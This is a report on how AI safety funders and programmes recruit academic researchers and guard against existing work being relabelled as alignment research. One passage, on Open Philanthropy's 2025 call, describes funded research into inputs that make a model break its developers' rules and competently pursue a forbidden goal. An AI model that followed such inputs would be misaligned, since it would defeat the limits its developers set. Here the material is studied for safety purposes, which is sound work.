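A funder can limit conflicts of interest by recording each adviser's employer, shareholdings and close friendships, and by keeping advisers out of decisions about their own employer. It should probably also keep them out of decisions about direct competitors, because an adviser at one company could harm another just by sounding unenthusiastic. But many of the people who know the newest models best work at a few rival companies, so this stricter rule would exclude them from many of the largest decisions. A sensible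 compromise is to ask them technical questions, such as whether an experiment would work on a current model, and leave funding decisions to people with no stake in them.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, appears to consult more widely. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements with the funder's technical safety team, lists interviewing outside experts among the duties. Anyone who drafts part of a new call also asks many people outside the organisation for their opinions. This gives each person less influence, but someone who answers a few questions is unlikely to know the funder's other grants as well as the four original advisers did.

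### Long-term grants to professors

Open Philanthropy's largest academic grants by 2017 included one to Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and another to Yoshua Bengio and several co-investigators in Montreal. It started with planning grants for other professors, which gave its staff time to learn where each professor's interests overlapped with their own before anyone committed to a project.

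This takes far more staff time per grant than a competition. It probably also protects better against relabelling, because staff can keep asking what would be different, and a vague answer is harder to sustain over several conversations than on a form. But staff who have spent months getting to know a professor may find it hard to say no.

Accepting a grant is weak evidence of what a researcher believes. Bengio was among the recipients in 2017, but he redirected his own research only after ChatGPT came out, more than five years later. The connection may still have made him more willing to change his mind. At the time, Dewey stated a more modest hope of involving students who were about to join the Montreal institute.

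### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

A typical academic grant pays for part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students, who then work on what the professor proposed. A fellowship pays the student directly, so the student can choose a subject that the supervisor would never have sought funding for. The supervisor then has to learn enough about the subject to give advice, which can introduce safety research to a professor who would have ignored an email about it.

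The Open Phil AI Fellowship chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants in 2018. Open Philanthropy wanted fellows to work out for themselves which research was most valuable. It suggested three broad subjects: teaching AI systems goals that are too complex to write down, making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, and understanding how trained models work inside. It also encouraged applications on other topics. Dewey was optimistic about the plan because students had more freedom to explore than people later in their careers.

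Such a programme can fail without anyone noticing. Students good enough to beat 25 others for a place could often have found other funding, so the fellowship may pay for doctorates that would have happened anyway. Supervisors can leave the student to work alone. Students may also drift back to topics their supervisor likes, because they need the supervisor's reference to get a job. A funder could check by asking supervisors, at the start and end of the fellowship, what they think of AI risk research and whether any of their other students have taken it up.

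A later version of the programme's page mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so the programme lasted into the 2020s. By 2025 the funder's main call for technical research offered project grants and start-up money for new professors, but did not list doctoral fellowships. Other organisations still offer them. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces the latest group from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can work together. One of the fellows, Tianyi Qiu, had already worked with Anthropic and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A fellowship like this can support good people, but it does less to bring new supervisors into the field if the fellows already belong to it.

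Many newcomers enter the field through short programmes that match them with a mentor. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentors that four of these programmes had listed publicly, and treated each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. A mentor has to supply a project and supervise a stranger, which is much more work than taking on a doctoral student who arrives with funding. People who volunteer for that presumably already care about safety, so mentoring programmes are a good way to keep them involved but a poor way to reach sceptical professors.

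### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, holds many of its Alignment Workshops alongside large machine learning conferences. A researcher already travelling to the conference only has to add a day or so to the trip. The *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) took place the day before ICLR and three days before the meeting that led to the Singapore Consensus. FAR.AI timed later workshops to coincide with NeurIPS in San Diego and ICML in Seoul.

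The events have grown since the *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, which had 129 participants. More than 150 researchers attended in Singapore, and more than 300 attended the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. Attendance then fell to just over 200 at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* in March and nearly 200 in Seoul in July.

In Vienna, 11 invited speakers gave talks, and 12 other people gave very short ones. About 250 researchers came to an open social event afterwards, and nearly 100 joined an informal day with 18 more short talks and five discussion sessions. With this format, a busy person can attend only the main day, while newcomers can stay to meet people. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* was off the record by default, which makes it easier for company staff to speak.

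FAR.AI's summary, also titled *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes a mix of company researchers, academics, officials and safety organisations. Speakers came from OpenAI, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and ETH Zurich, among others. Noam Brown of OpenAI warned that a single test score can hide a large difference between models. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cybersecurity test and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer thinking. The gap was much bigger when Brown compared them at equal thinking time. A funder of safety tests could act on this immediately by paying for tests at several levels of computing power.

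Attendees at the London workshop were probably more sympathetic to safety research than machine learning researchers as a whole. One attendee, who came through a safety fellowship, wrote in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) that the bar to attend was higher than expected. A high bar makes the event more attractive to senior researchers. But if organisers judge applicants partly by their interest in alignment, few sceptics will apply, and those who do won't get in.

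There is little evidence of the workshops' effects. FAR.AI's *Events* page describes aims, such as uniting experts and shaping research priorities, and quotes satisfied participants. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin called the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time he had attended. Anca Dragan, who directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said it was becoming her "go-to event in alignment". These comments show that respected researchers value the event, which matters if the aim is to keep them involved. Dragan had already decided to work on safety, so her praise is little evidence of whether the workshops change anyone's plans.

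The cost of the workshops is also unclear. According to FAR.AI's *News* page, funders including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences committed more than $30 million to the organisation in 2025, but that covers its research as well as its events.

Even a successful workshop can leave it unclear whether the participants' research has changed. When Open Philanthropy invited academics to give talks on alignment in 2017, Dewey was pleased that they quickly took to the problem and explored ideas closely related to their earlier work. They may have found a way to apply their expertise to alignment, or they may only have described their existing work in new terms. FAR.AI could get much better evidence by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off, then comparing the work of those accepted and those rejected a year later.

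### Calls for proposals in 2025 and 2026

Funders now have far more money for such arrangements than they had in 2015. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million, and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 estimate is much higher than Transformer's figure for the same funder, apparently because they counted different grants. Coefficient Giving usually finds grants through its own research rather than through applications, according to the bulletin.

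Open Philanthropy's biggest recent call for technical work was its *Request for Proposals* (2025), with an expected budget of about $40 million. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the staff expected to answer within two weeks. Small grants then needed little more than a fuller plan and a short video call, while larger ones involved more discussion. The staff made the decisions themselves. They had drawn up 21 research areas with their technical advisers, and admitted the list was biased towards areas the grant evaluators knew.

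The call also offered start-up money to new and incoming professors. This is a promising time to approach them, because they are choosing what their new labs will work on and have fewer existing projects to relabel. Established professors receive grants too. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), their team got $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer and stronger. That is about $206,000 a year, more than three times the average for many projects in the 2015 competition.

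The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads a coalition of funders called the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute first judged short applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the quality of the team. Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks improving its plan with a "Research Sponsor", an expert the project assigned. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment, and each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

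More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101, had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess them, and funded 60. The coalition's total funding had grown to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Those funded included prominent people from outside machine learning, such as the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who want to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

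The UK government announced that an expert advisory board would guide the project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named three of the board's members: Bengio, computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. LawZero, which Bengio founded, is one of the 60 grantees, and OpenAI is now one of the funders. Under the published rules, the panel makes the final assessment and the advisory board has no stated role in it, so Bengio may have had no part in LawZero's grant. The institute could clear this up with very little work by publishing who took part in each decision.

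Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. According to the bulletin, it made 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025, with an estimated two staff members working on them. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026), a listing of the foundation's latest call, describes grants of up to $1 million for some projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for others, over one to three years. The listing does not name the judges, but with so few staff, the foundation presumably relies heavily on outside reviewers.

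AI companies run their own programmes and normally choose the participants. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. Anthropic's new residency is a much bigger commitment for researchers, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A professor who takes part may see much more of how a leading company works than an outside adviser can, but may also become less willing to criticise it.

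Independent funders may also depend on these companies, though less directly. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. A sudden cut would most hurt professors and students with three-year plans. A funder can protect them by setting aside the full amount when it makes a grant, which would also avoid the trouble that one-year payments caused in 2015.

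### Comparing the safeguards against relabelling

| Programme | Who judges | Main safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 competition | A review panel | The panel's judgement, then progress reports | The panel may not know what applicants would do anyway |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | The funder's staff | Detailed eligibility rules for each subject | The staff favour subjects they know |
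| Alignment Project | Expert reviewers and a moderation board; funders may add scores | Test of originality, work with a sponsor, payment by milestone | Work already under way can meet milestones easily |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Not named in the public listing | Focus on risks from the most advanced systems | The subject is broad enough to include much existing work |
| Thinking Machines' grants | The company | Credits that pay only for its own service | The company can favour research that suits it |

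Coefficient Giving's eligibility rules are the most specific of these safeguards. For example, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) covers research on inputs that make a model break its developers' rules. Most such research only has to get a model to answer a question it should have refused. To qualify, a project had to find inputs that made a model competently pursue a forbidden goal, because the funder expected simple mistakes to disappear as models improved. A researcher couldn't meet that condition just by rewriting an introduction. However, someone already working on exactly this problem could still apply for money to continue, and the rules may shut out good ideas the staff hadn't thought of.

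The Alignment Project's rules are less specific about subjects but cover more stages. Applicants listed five earlier pieces of work, which reviewers could compare with the new plan, and the proposal had to go beyond small improvements to existing research. However, the timetable allowed only a week between the application deadline and the first results, which is very little time to make that comparison 800 times. A sponsor could spot a relabelled project during the four weeks with the applicant, but could also end up teaching the applicant to describe it better.

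Paying by milestone protects a funder better against failed projects than against researchers relabelling existing work. The institute normally pays each month after the work is done, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. A researcher who has already solved half the problem will easily meet those targets, while someone who tries something new may miss them.

One of the 60 funded projects shows how hard it can be to separate alignment research from ordinary research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a method for training AI models more predictably, which Silverstein had already helped to develop. They will test it at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training towards safer models. The larger test is ordinary research that would be useful under any grant, while the work on steering is specific to alignment. A funder can support both,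 but it needs to know how much of its money goes to each.

Every programme in the table would benefit from asking applicants what they will do if they don't get the grant, and which current project they will drop if they do. Applicants may exaggerate, so funders should also check what rejected applicants went on to do. The Alignment Project is well placed to try this because it shortlisted 41 teams that it did not fund. If most of them did much the same research with other funding, the grants probably changed less than the list of 60 projects suggests. The funded teams were presumably stronger on average, so the fairest comparison is between teams that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff.
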